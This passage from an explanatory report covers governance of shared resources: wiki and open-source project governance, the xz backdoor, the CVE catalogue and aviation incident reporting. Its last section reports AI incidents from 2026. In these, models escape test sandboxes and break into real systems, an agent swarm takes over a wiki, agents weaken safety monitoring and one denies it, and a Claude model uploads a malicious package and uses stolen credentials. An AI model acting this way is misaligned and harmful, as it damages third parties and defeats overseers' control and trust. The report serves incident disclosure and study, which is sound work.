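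Projects that followed the voting procedures were more likely to graduate, as were those that did more work on handling patches, which are proposed corrections to the code. Projects that discussed their reports to the Incubator more often were less likely to graduate. This is probably because Apache asks struggling projects to report more often, so the trouble came first, as it did with the forest guards in India. With measures of governance included, the statistical model classified 93.7 per cent of projects correctly, but it used data from their whole time in the Incubator, so this result doesn't show that it could predict graduation early on.

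*Leveraging Language Models to Discover Evidence-Based Actions for OSS Sustainability* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that displays monthly forecasts for 273 Incubator projects and signals a downturn when the chance of graduation falls below one half. The tool could show mentors which projects may need help, but according to the 2021 forecasting paper, only experiments can show whether acting on a forecast saves a project.

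### How power concentrates as wikis grow

A single leader may suit a project of two people better than a community of hundreds. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, Shaw and Hill (2014) tested the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy". It holds that as a membership organisation grows, a few early members take control, and their interests then diverge from everyone else's. Shaw and Hill analysed every edit up to April 2010 on 683 of the largest wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). Volunteers wrote these wikis, and some held formal powers as administrators.

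Growth went with three changes:

- When the number of registered contributors rose by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of appointing a new administrator fell by 19 per cent.
- A 1 per cent rise in accounts went with 3 per cent more administrative edits by administrators, for the same total of administrative activity.
- The same rise went with 5 per cent more cases in which administrators undid the work of experienced members, for the same number of edits by those members.

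The first change could be harmless, since a wiki that already has enough administrators needs fewer new ones. The third is harder to explain away because the people whose work was removed were not vandals or beginners, although some of their edits may have deserved removal. Shaw and Hill also note that some wikis stayed more democratic than others. Their results show that openness to contributors does not by itself give those contributors a say in the rules, but they do not show that wikis with entrenched leaders died sooner.

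### The cost of requiring an account

Ostrom's first principle suggests that a community should know who its members are. Wikipedia has long let people edit without an account, even though by some measures unregistered editors cause as much as 97 per cent of its vandalism. Requiring an account seems an obvious remedy, since creating one takes little effort and gives each contributor a name others can recognise.

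In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that suddenly began requiring contributors to have accounts. Slightly more people created accounts, and low-quality contributions fell sharply, but most of the edits that the wikis lost were good ones. Because the study compared contributions immediately before and after the change, the requirement probably caused these differences.

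People who already had accounts also contributed less, although the new rule required little of them. The Community Data Science Collective's summary of the paper, *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, explains that unregistered edits, often poor ones, had apparently prompted regular members to do more. A poor edit can remind an expert that an article needs work. The study measured short-term effects, so it doesn't show whether requiring accounts might build a more committed community over several years.

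This complicates the idea that a knowledge commons needs a loose boundary around its users and a tighter one around its contributors. Even a low barrier to contributing prevents some good edits, which administrators can easily overlook because they see only the vandalism they have stopped. The barrier is more useful where mistakes are hard to reverse. Anyone can undo a bad wiki edit in seconds, but a bad change to software may run on thousands of servers before anyone notices.

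### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of programs for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators now suspect belonged to the same operation, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and pressed him to appoint another maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded them that this was an unpaid hobby project.

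Jia Tan kept helping, and by early 2023 was accepting changes and publishing releases. Two releases in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Its code was hidden in files that were supposedly for testing the compression. The instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged releases, not in the public code repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

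Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by luck. He noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should, traced the delay to xz, and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions and a few fast-updating versions of Linux. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

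The attack exploited openness to new developers, which usually keeps a project alive. Successful SourceForge projects tended to gain a developer, and AriaTosca died because nobody could accept newcomers' work. By those standards, xz looked healthier once Jia Tan had arrived. The project had a boundary, since only trusted people could publish a release, but two years of good work were enough to cross it. It lacked monitoring, Ostrom's fourth principle, because nobody was responsible for checking the code, even though anyone could inspect it.

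Such checking is underfunded because its benefits go to all users, most of whom pay nothing. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of business customers, 60 per cent of maintainers said they were not paid for the work. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), estimated that writing widely used open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, but that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every firm that used it had to write its own. The second figure is hypothetical, since firms would buy or share software rather than each write their own.

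Governments and large companies have begun to cover some of the cost. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance of software it considers public infrastructure. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security from technology companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Such grants can pay for audits and extra staff, but a maintainer who depends on them has to reapply or hope the donor stays interested.

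### Machine-written bug reports and code

AI has reduced the work of producing a contribution more than the work of checking one. The case of curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, is well documented because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures. The project used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about 20 per cent of that year's reports were worthless AI output, and that only about 5 per cent of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of the seven-person security team would look at each report, for between half an hour and several hours.

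A false report took a few minutes to write and might earn thousands of dollars, so curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. People who wanted to help could still report problems, and some of them were using AI well. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of problems that AI tools had found, which led to about 50 fixes.

Better tools have since changed the problem. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, wrote in spring 2026 that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Unlike false reports, which only waste time, correct ones require someone to act on them. Public catalogues of software flaws have seen the same increase.

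Projects have also had to decide what to do about machine-written code:

| Project | Rule |
|---|---|
| Gentoo, a version of Linux (April 2024) | Forbids contributions made with AI language tools |
| QEMU, which emulates computers (June 2025) | Declines AI-generated code, because its copyright status is unclear |
| Fedora, a version of Linux (October 2025) | Allows AI help; contributors should disclose significant use and answer for the result |
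| tldraw, a drawing tool (January 2026) | Closes code contributions from outsiders automatically |

A ban is hard to enforce, since a reviewer often cannot tell how someone wrote a piece of code. Fedora's rule avoids that difficulty by holding contributors responsible for their code whatever tools they used, but someone still has to read the code. Tldraw's rule saves the most time. In February 2026 GitHub, the largest host of open-source projects, made such closures easier by letting projects limit code contributions to existing collaborators or turn them off altogether. If software resembles the wikis that Hill and Shaw studied, projects that close will lose some good contributions and future maintainers as well as the bad contributions. Closing may still be worthwhile, because reviewing code takes far longer than undoing a wiki edit.

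### Crawlers and missing readers

AI companies also take from these commons in bulk, using crawlers (programs that download web pages automatically) to collect text, images and code for training models and answering questions. Although the content is non-rival, downloading it takes up limited server capacity. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and videos had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. These programs accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Their traffic is more expensive because crawlers also request obscure pages, which the foundation's central servers have to supply, while people tend to read popular pages, which it stores close to them.

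Smaller projects are less able to absorb the cost of AI crawlers. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, said in 2024 that blocking them had cut its daily traffic from 800 to 200 gigabytes and saved about $1,500 a month. Many open-source sites now use Anubis, a program released in 2025 that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computational puzzle before a page loads. One reader hardly notices the delay, but a crawler that requests millions of pages has to spend computing power on millions of puzzles. The puzzles can also block harmless programs, such as archiving tools, and people with old devices.

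In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views of Wikipedia over the preceding months had been about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. It made this comparison after improving its detection of crawlers that pose as people and revising its earlier figures to match. It attributed the fall to search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and to young people looking for information on social video platforms. Readers who get an answer elsewhere do not see the edit button or the appeal for donations. Wikipedia could therefore become more widely used while losing the visits that bring in editors and most of its money.

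The English Wikipedia's editors have tightened their rules on contributions. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to immediately delete articles that showed clear signs of having been written by a machine and not checked by a person. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for tasks such as light copy-editing and translation.

The foundation also charges for heavy use through Wikimedia Enterprise, a service launched in 2021 that sells companies fast, structured and reliable feeds of Wikipedia's content. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. Unlike GISAID, the foundation cannot use a feed to control what people do with the data, because anyone is free to copy and republish the articles. It charges for delivering them, which uses server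 capacity and staff time. A company can still crawl the site instead of paying, so the income depends on making the feed more convenient than crawling and on limiting crawlers that overload the servers.

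## The CVE Program: a shared catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program keeps a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw gets one identifier, called a CVE ID, and a short record that describes it. The xz backdoor, for example, is CVE-2024-3094. Before the catalogue opened in 1999, two security tools could use different names for the same flaw, and a customer who ran both could not easily tell whether the tools had found one flaw or two. Vendors, researchers and the people who defend computer networks now use the same IDs.

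Anyone can read and copy the records for free, but someone with the right skills has to check each report, decide how many flaws it describes and write the record. CVE Numbering Authorities do most of this work. These organisations may assign IDs within an agreed scope, usually their own products. According to NIST, the US standards agency, which analyses the records in a separate database, they volunteer their time, pay no fee and sign no contract. They must still follow the programme's rules.

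### How a flaw gets a record

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lay down the procedure:

1. The person who finds a flaw contacts the numbering authority with the most appropriate scope, usually the vendor. That authority has the right of first refusal.
2. The authority decides whether the report describes a vulnerability, and whether it describes more than one. The main test is whether each problem could be fixed independently of the others. If one error occurs only when another does, they count as a single flaw.
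3. The authority assigns an ID, which can stay private while the vendor prepares a fix.
4. Once the authority has made the ID public, it must publish the record within 72 hours, and preferably within 24. The record must name an affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in English and link to another public source.
5. The authority can later correct, split, merge or reject the record, and anyone may dispute it.

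The ID, the record and the fix may therefore appear at different times. In November 2026, two flaws known together as PHP2Shell received the IDs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619. *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), a briefing by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, cites media reports that information about the flaws leaked before the security updates came out. Authorities reserve IDs in blocks and do not use all of them, so the high numbers don't mean that the catalogue gained 109,000 records that year.

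The right of first refusal creates a conflict of interest, since a vendor may prefer not to admit that its product has a flaw. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of authorities. If the Root decides that the flaw is a real vulnerability, it must have another authority assign the ID within a further 72 hours. Vendors have more power over flaws that are still secret, because the finder has to go through a dispute procedure if the vendor denies that the flaw exists.

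Many vendors are not numbering authorities. MITRE, the American non-profit that operates the programme, prefers those vendors to request IDs themselves, but it will accept a valid request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable. Other projects file through a larger partner. DPDK, an open-source project for fast network processing, files through the software company Red Hat (Coquelin, 2026, *Technical board meeting minutes for June 10th 2026*). It had a volunteer to file for one component but still needed people for others.

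### Who runs the catalogue

MITRE issued all CVE IDs from 1999 to 2016, according to workshop slides from the CVE Program (2022). The programme's Board then agreed to share the work with other organisations. By September 2025 there were more than 460 numbering authorities.

| Level | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Numbering authorities | Vendors, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams | Assign IDs and publish records within their scope |
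| Authorities of last resort | MITRE, among others | Cover flaws that no other authority handles |
| Roots | Organisations that oversee a group of authorities | Recruit and train authorities, approve their scopes, review breaches |
| Top-Level Roots | MITRE, CISA and, since December 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA | Each run a branch of the hierarchy |
| Board | 24 members from companies, public agencies and elsewhere | Approve rules and exceptions, revoke an authority's status |
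| Secretariat | MITRE | Administers the programme |
| Funder | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Pays MITRE under a contract |

When two authorities cannot agree on which of them should number a flaw, the lowest body that oversees both decides. A Root can add rules for its own branch if they do not conflict with the general ones.

Several Board members work for companies that are numbering authorities, including Microsoft and Red Hat, so they help write rules that their employers must follow. The people who use the data have less say in them. In a strategy paper, CISA (2025) promised better representation for these users and for academics, open-source developers and other governments.

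### The near lapse of April 2025

SC Media (2026) reports that CISA extended its contract with MITRE one day before it was due to expire in April 2025. That year the agency reportedly laid off more than a thousand people and lost nearly $500 million in funding. The extension lasted eleven months, until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* (2025).

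Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program's 'Quality Era'* (2025) describes the crisis, during which members of the Board announced a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, that could take over the catalogue. The following month, numbering authorities named stable funding as a top concern in their regular peer meetings, according to a CVE Program report (2025).

CISA later said that it would keep paying MITRE after the eleven months ended. But ChannelNews, a French trade publication, reported that the terms of the new contract were unclear and that even the Board, which approves the programme's rules, had not seen it. The Board therefore does not know what MITRE has agreed to deliver or when the money might next run out. At a conference in spring 2026, Board member Katie Noble still called funding a large problem, IT Brew (2026) reports. Her colleague Lisa Olson complained that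 everything took "forever" because of bureaucracy.

The programme's annual budget and the status of its intellectual property are not public either, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's reform proposal, *CVE at a Crossroads*. Anyone who wanted to fork the catalogue would need to know both. The records are free to copy, but "CVE" is a registered trademark of MITRE, so a successor might have to use another name.

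### One funder or several

CISA wants to remain in charge of the program. In its 2025 strategy paper, the agency argues that software companies face a conflict between telling customers about flaws and protecting their reputations and sales, so the catalogue might become less open if they controlled it. CISA also warns that other forms of stewardship could be unstable or give donors too much influence. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Andersen, then a senior CISA official, adds that a public agency is accountable for protecting infrastructure, while companies put shareholders first.

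These are good reasons to keep vendors from controlling the catalogue, but not for one government to pay for all of it. Other governments could contribute without giving companies any more power. A sole funder also has more influence than any one of several donors would. Andersen calls CISA a neutral steward, but he also calls the catalogue a "national asset", which is unlikely to reassure the other countries that depend on it. CISA itself is evaluating ways to diversify the funding, according to the strategy paper.

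The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a successor called the Global Vulnerability Catalog. Governments, philanthropies and industry would fund it, and its governing body would include other countries and the people who use the records. The catalog would provide only the shared identifiers and records, and each country or region could build its own services on top.

With shared funding, governments could also free-ride on one another, and negotiations could take years, as the WHO talks on pathogen data have. A more modest step would be for several governments to fund a reserve that could keep the catalogue running for a year if a contract lapsed. This would leave CISA in its present role, and it would have made April 2025 much less of an emergency. The right size for the reserve is hard to estimate while the budget is secret.

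### Rival catalogues

The near lapse also drew attention to European alternatives. ENISA runs the European Union Vulnerability Database, which uses CVE IDs. The database could keep existing records available if the American site went down, but it would need another source of IDs for new flaws. In 2025 CIRCL, a Luxembourg computer-security centre, started a more independent system called GCVE, in which participating organisations issue their own identifiers without going through a central body.

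Splitting the catalogue would make its identifiers less useful, because their value comes from everyone using the same ones. Splitting a software project doesn't cause this problem, since each version can still be useful to its own users. If half the world's vendors moved to another system, defenders would have to work out which entries in the two catalogues referred to the same flaw. This makes members reluctant to leave, which weakens their bargaining position with the funder. It also means that a backup works best if it keeps the old IDs and can issue new ones in the same format.

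ENISA became a numbering authority in 2024, a Root in November 2025 and the third Top-Level Root in December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Joins CISA and MITRE As Top-Level Root in the CVE Program*, it can now recruit and oversee European authorities, and existing ones can choose to move under it. Joining the programme has given Europe more say in how it works, but the programme still depends on CISA's contract with MITRE.

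### More flaws than people can check

The programme published more than 67,000 records from the start of 2026 to 18 September, or about 257 a day. According to SC Media, a forecasting site projected about 96,000 for the full year, roughly twice the total for 2025.

AI is part of the reason, because researchers use models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos to find vulnerabilities in far more code than they could read themselves. At the spring conference, Madison Ficorilli of GitHub said that vulnerability reports there had risen by 224 per cent in three months, and that the quality of CVE records had fallen. In *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, O'Flaherty (2026) links the growth to AI and points to Microsoft's October 2026 updates, which fixed 1,411 flaws. AI's exact share is unclear, because these figures do not separate flaws found with AI from the rest and there are also more numbering authorities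 than before.

Each flaw takes time from both the authority that numbers it and the project's maintainers. In August 2026 the Board discussed a pilot in which "frontier AI researchers", organisations that could find flaws on a very large scale, would become numbering authorities under the existing rules, with some extra expectations. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August record concerns about scope, credit and duplicate findings. If two companies run similar models on the same code, both may find the same flaw and give it different IDs, which would defeat the catalogue's purpose.

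CISA published a framework for improving the catalogue in September, which Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, presents as a response to rising volumes. It covers four areas:

| Area | Examples of proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Governance | Speed of decisions; conflicts of interest found and resolved; trust among partners |
| Participation | Number and variety of active authorities; attendance at working groups |
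| Data infrastructure | Reliability of the systems; frequency of validation errors |
| Record content | Share of records that meet quality criteria; rate of later corrections |

In IT Pro's *How CISA plans to shake up the CVE program*, Ronald Lewis of Black Duck, a security company with a seat on the Board, said that the aims were too vague. He asked what error rate would be acceptable and how quickly authorities should respond. Some of the measures are also ambiguous. Finding more conflicts of interest could mean that more exist or that the programme has become better at detecting them. More corrections could mean worse records or more careful upkeep.

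According to CISA, in August 2025, 79.9 per cent of the authorities that had published a record in the previous six months included a severity score and the type of weakness, up from 70.5 per cent a year earlier. This figure counts authorities rather than records, so it does not show how much of the catalogue is complete. A company that publishes three records has the same weight as one that publishes thousands.

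### From advice to obligation: one flaw per record

In summer 2026, a numbering authority was putting several vulnerabilities into single records. It told the programme that volumes were rising and that grouping flaws was more efficient. The rules recommended separate IDs but did not require them, since they stated that authorities "SHOULD" assign different IDs to separate vulnerabilities and used "MUST" for obligations.

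The authority's approach makes some sense when one update fixes three flaws, because a customer who installs it does not need to tell them apart. But if attackers exploit one of the flaws before the update comes out, a warning that cites the shared ID does not identify which one, so a company investigating a possible break-in does not know what traces to look for. Security scanners and severity scores also treat each record as one flaw. Sharing an ID saves the authority from writing two more records, but thousands of customers have to sort out the resulting confusion.

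The Board responded cautiously at first. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 5 August describe plans to add explanatory notes to the grouped records, find out how common the practice was and consult other authorities. Version 4.2.0 of the rules took effect on 25 August with the recommendation unchanged.

By 2 September the Board had decided to act faster. Thirteen of its 24 members attended that day's meeting, and the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list the next steps. The Board and Secretariat would find every provision related to the one-flaw rule and replace "SHOULD" with "MUST" where it applied. The Board would then vote over one week. Meanwhile, the Secretariat would review known grouped records, and the programme would explain the change to its members.

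A week is short compared with the process for the last major revision of the rules. According to the CVE Program (2024), work on version 4.0 began in mid-2022 and included long internal consultations and two weeks of public comment before the Board voted in April 2024. That revision was partly meant to make later small changes easier, but the rules still require advance notice and a chance to comment. The authorities most affected by this change are those already short of staff. The Board also discussed creating a separate group to maintain the rules, with some members drawn from the authorities. Its existing strategy group was struggling to find a co-chair.

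Changing the verb may not be enough. Another provision advises an authority to assign a single ID when it is uncertain whether two problems can be fixed independently. An overworked authority could claim uncertainty, and a Root would have to examine the code to prove otherwise. Rule changes also cannot apply to records already published, so the grouped records may stay grouped unless the authority splits them itself.

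### A ladder of penalties

The Board also asked for a formal series of steps against authorities that break the rules. These would start with a notice, followed by corrective action or retraining, then stronger consequences, and could end in removal from the programme. They would be graduated sanctions like those Ostrom found in irrigation communities. The programme has a precedent for them, since an older edition of its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* referred to examples of "remediation and sanctions".

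Under version 4.2.0 of the rules, a Root must review serious or repeated breaches and notify the authority, and the Board may revoke the authority's status. The measures for late records are milder. If an ID has been public for 24 hours without a record, the Secretariat may publicly name the authority responsible. The same kind of public embarrassment kept genome laboratories releasing their data. Anyone can report such an ID through MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* page. If the authority itself disclosed the ID and there is still no record after 72 hours, its Root can have an authority of last resort publish one.

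None of these measures deals well with an authority that publishes on time but groups several flaws under one number. Expulsion would hurt the programme as well as the offender, because someone else, probably an authority of last resort, would have to number a large vendor's flaws. Those authorities handle so many requests that the rules already let them limit their service. A vendor could reasonably doubt that the Board would expel it, so the Board needs smaller penalties that it would actually use.

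The middle steps will be hard to design because authorities are volunteers, so the programme has no payments to withhold. It could suspend an authority's right of first refusal. The rules already treat that right as waived if an authority accepts requests only under restrictive terms. A suspension would still create work for someone else, but only for a limited time.

The programme posted the September minutes on 9 October. As of early December 2026, version 4.2.0 still appears to be the latest edition of the rules. If so, one flaw per record is still advice, and the ladder has not yet been adopted.

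## Incident reporting in aviation and in AI

Incident reports describe events, unlike entries in the CVE catalogue, which describe flaws in products. Often only the person who made the mistake can write the report. A shared pool of such reports therefore depends on candour as well as on the work of the people who read them, and aviation has spent fifty years learning how to get both.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and everyone aboard died. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning other pilots.

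The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. An early FAA form offered protection from discipline to people who reported an incident within five days. But the FAA also punishes pilots, and it admitted, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, that this role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over anyone's licence, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding.

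### How NASA handles a report

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the procedure:

1. Anyone may file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators. To qualify for protection from penalties, people must file within 10 days of a violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.
2. Two analysts, usually experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. They group reports about the same event.
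3. If the report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends that organisation an alert without names. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might not see in bad weather.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter for details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the people involved and returns the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, stamped with the date. It keeps no copy.
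5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

The date-stamped strip protects the person who filed the report if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. The FAA can still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent and it has not found them in violation in the previous five years. A pilot who suspects that a controller noticed an error therefore has a strong reason to report it.

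The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA may not ask NASA for any other report or use it as evidence. In 2021 the FAA said that NASA had never breached confidentiality.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. In a 2025 filing, the *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 a year. About 85 per cent of reports come through airlines' own reporting programmes. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report, so analysts' time is the scarce resource. In an older, undated InvestigateWest article, the system's director said that only a fifth of reports were fully processed and that funding had been flat since 1997.

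NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. Because filing is voluntary, the number of reports also cannot show how often incidents happen. A rise may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more willing to report.

### Pooled flight data and the team that acts on it

Airlines also collect data that does not depend on anyone choosing to report. Flight recorders log speed, altitude and warnings on every flight. In 2007 the FAA and seven airlines began to pool these records with employees' reports and the FAA's own data, in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). More than 220 operators now take part, according to ASIAS. MITRE, which also runs the CVE catalogue, analyses the data.

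Members promise to use the pooled data only for safety. In return, an airline can compare its own record with an average that does not identify its competitors. The pool also relies on reports that staff make to their employers. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) encourages these reports as a way to find the precursors of accidents.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, decides what to do about the hazards. For example, the pooled reports showed that pilots were starting to ignore warnings that they were too close to the ground, because too many were false. ASIAS identified what triggered the false warnings, CAST developed remedies, and pilots then reported fewer false warnings. Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) says that inspectors may watch an airline more closely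 if it has not considered a risk that CAST identified.

### Why reporting cannot take all the credit

The risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. The FAA attributes this to CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and nobody has separated their effects. The decline also did not coincide with the start of ASRS, which had already operated for more than twenty years, or of ASIAS, which started when most of the decline was over. NASA itself calls the number of accidents that ASRS has prevented "unknowable".

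Accident figures vary from year to year. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026), citing the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that airliner accidents fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, while deaths rose from 268 to more than 400.

Sixty-seven people died on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), by the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, sets out what the authorities could have known beforehand. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters there through their airlines' voluntary reporting programmes, about 18 a year. Automatic tracking showed that aeroplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each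 other about 390 times a month. Many of those encounters were probably harmless, but the voluntary reports gave little idea of how common they were.

The FAA had both kinds of data and missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 events around the airport, but its reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none as a near collision. After a near collision in 2013, local controllers proposed moving or closing the helicopter route, but their superiors did not act. The airline involved in the 2025 crash had no access to the tracking data, and the army did not take part in ASIAS. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off collision warnings in other cockpits, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

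According to testimony to the NTSB reported by the Washington Examiner, FAA staff still feared retaliation, and managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad". NASA can protect people from the regulator when they file a report, but that does not stop a manager from discouraging them from filing one.

### AI incident databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, was modelled on aviation's databases. Anyone can submit a published account of harm, or near harm, involving an AI system. Volunteer and staff editors decide whether it qualifies and group accounts of the same event. In 2023, the OECD launched a more automated monitor. Its software scans news from around the world, picks out articles about harms and hazards from AI, and groups them by incident.

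Collecting AI incidents from news reports needs no cooperation from developers, so it can include events they would prefer to hide. But it misses whatever journalists don't report. A deepfake of a politician gets attention, while a faulty hiring tool may reject people for years without any of them knowing that software made the decision. Coverage also varies by language and country, and the count can rise simply because newspapers have become more interested in AI.

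Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). They accepted the criticism that news reports reveal too little about technical failures. A newspaper can report that a car braked for no apparent reason, for example, but it rarely has the logs that would explain why. The researchers concluded that the database is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to incidents.

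AI incidents are also hard to count and classify consistently. Paeth and colleagues, who work on the database, reviewed more than 750 incidents for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). They found recurring ambiguities about how to divide and classify events, and some uncertainty that editors cannot avoid. If a benefits agency uses a faulty algorithm for five years, for instance, an editor could record one incident or thousands. Comparing totals between years or databases is risky unless the editors used the same counting rule.

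Developers' own documents contain cases of a different kind. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by a non-profit that tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Twenty-one came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI post. A company that publishes more will appear more often, so these counts do not mean that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. METR notes that many of the public accounts contain too little detail to interpret easily. Companies also shared two further incidents with METR anonymously, a small step towards a reporting system like the one NASA runs for pilots.

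### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test, and had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In August it published a longer account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, with lessons for security and training. Two independent firms published reports on the same day, but Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

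OpenAI was less open about another case. Earlier in the year a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in September, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security breach, for which it had an established procedure, and the wiki case as another example of misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment.

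That distinction would have made little difference to the wiki's owners. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents and promised a framework, Gizmodo reported. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Four days later, ABC News reported, it described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring and one of the agents falsely denied it.

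OpenAI's July disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began the check on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was tasked with breaking into a fictional company and told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company, and the model then used credentials stolen from that company.

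Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached had noticed nothing. A database built from news reports could not have recorded these incidents, because nobody outside Anthropic knew what had happened.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation after rerunning the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 usually continued its attack even as the evidence that its targets were real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In July the company had also been somewhat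 reassured by a research model that stopped when it realised its target was real, but in most reruns that model continued.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It published the Mythos 5 transcript, gave METR access for an independent investigation and promised clear criteria for future reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests.

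Anthropic could correct its explanation because it had kept the transcripts, which shows why investigators need more than a summary. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

### What the law requires

Several laws now oblige developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to governments:

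| Law | In force | What developers must report | Deadline |
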